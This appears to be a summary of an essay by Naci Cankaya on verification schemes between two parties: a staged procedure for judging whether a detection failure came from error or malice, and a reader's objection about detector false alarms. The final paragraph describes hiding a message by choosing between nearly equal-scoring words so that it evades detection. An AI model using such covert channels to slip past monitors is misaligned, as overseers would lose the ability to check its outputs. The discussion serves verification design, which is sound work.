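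Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a procedure for deciding whether a failure was due to technical error or malice. Each step would disclose more than the last. The two sides would first test the system to learn what usually causes false alarms. In normal operation, the checking room might release only the hashes of the records it had checked. After a failure, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data. Cankaya leaves the later steps open, partly because they are political. They might include replaying neighbouring records, examining maintenance logs, opening the server and, as a last resort, letting people from both sides read the reply.

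Each step of an investigation would expose more of the prover's secrets, so a verifier might raise false alarms to learn them. But if the prover could refuse to continue, a cheating prover would refuse whenever the investigation came close to catching it. Cankaya also warns that treating every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of overconfidence in ambiguous evidence.

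In a comment to Naci Cankaya, a reader objects that no procedure can make up for a poor detector, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits how reliably anyone can assign blame. This is only partly true, because opening a server can produce evidence that does not depend on the detector. But if a prover hid its message by choosing between words with nearly equal scores, there would be no secret hardware to find, and investigators might never be able to tell its choices from rounding errors.
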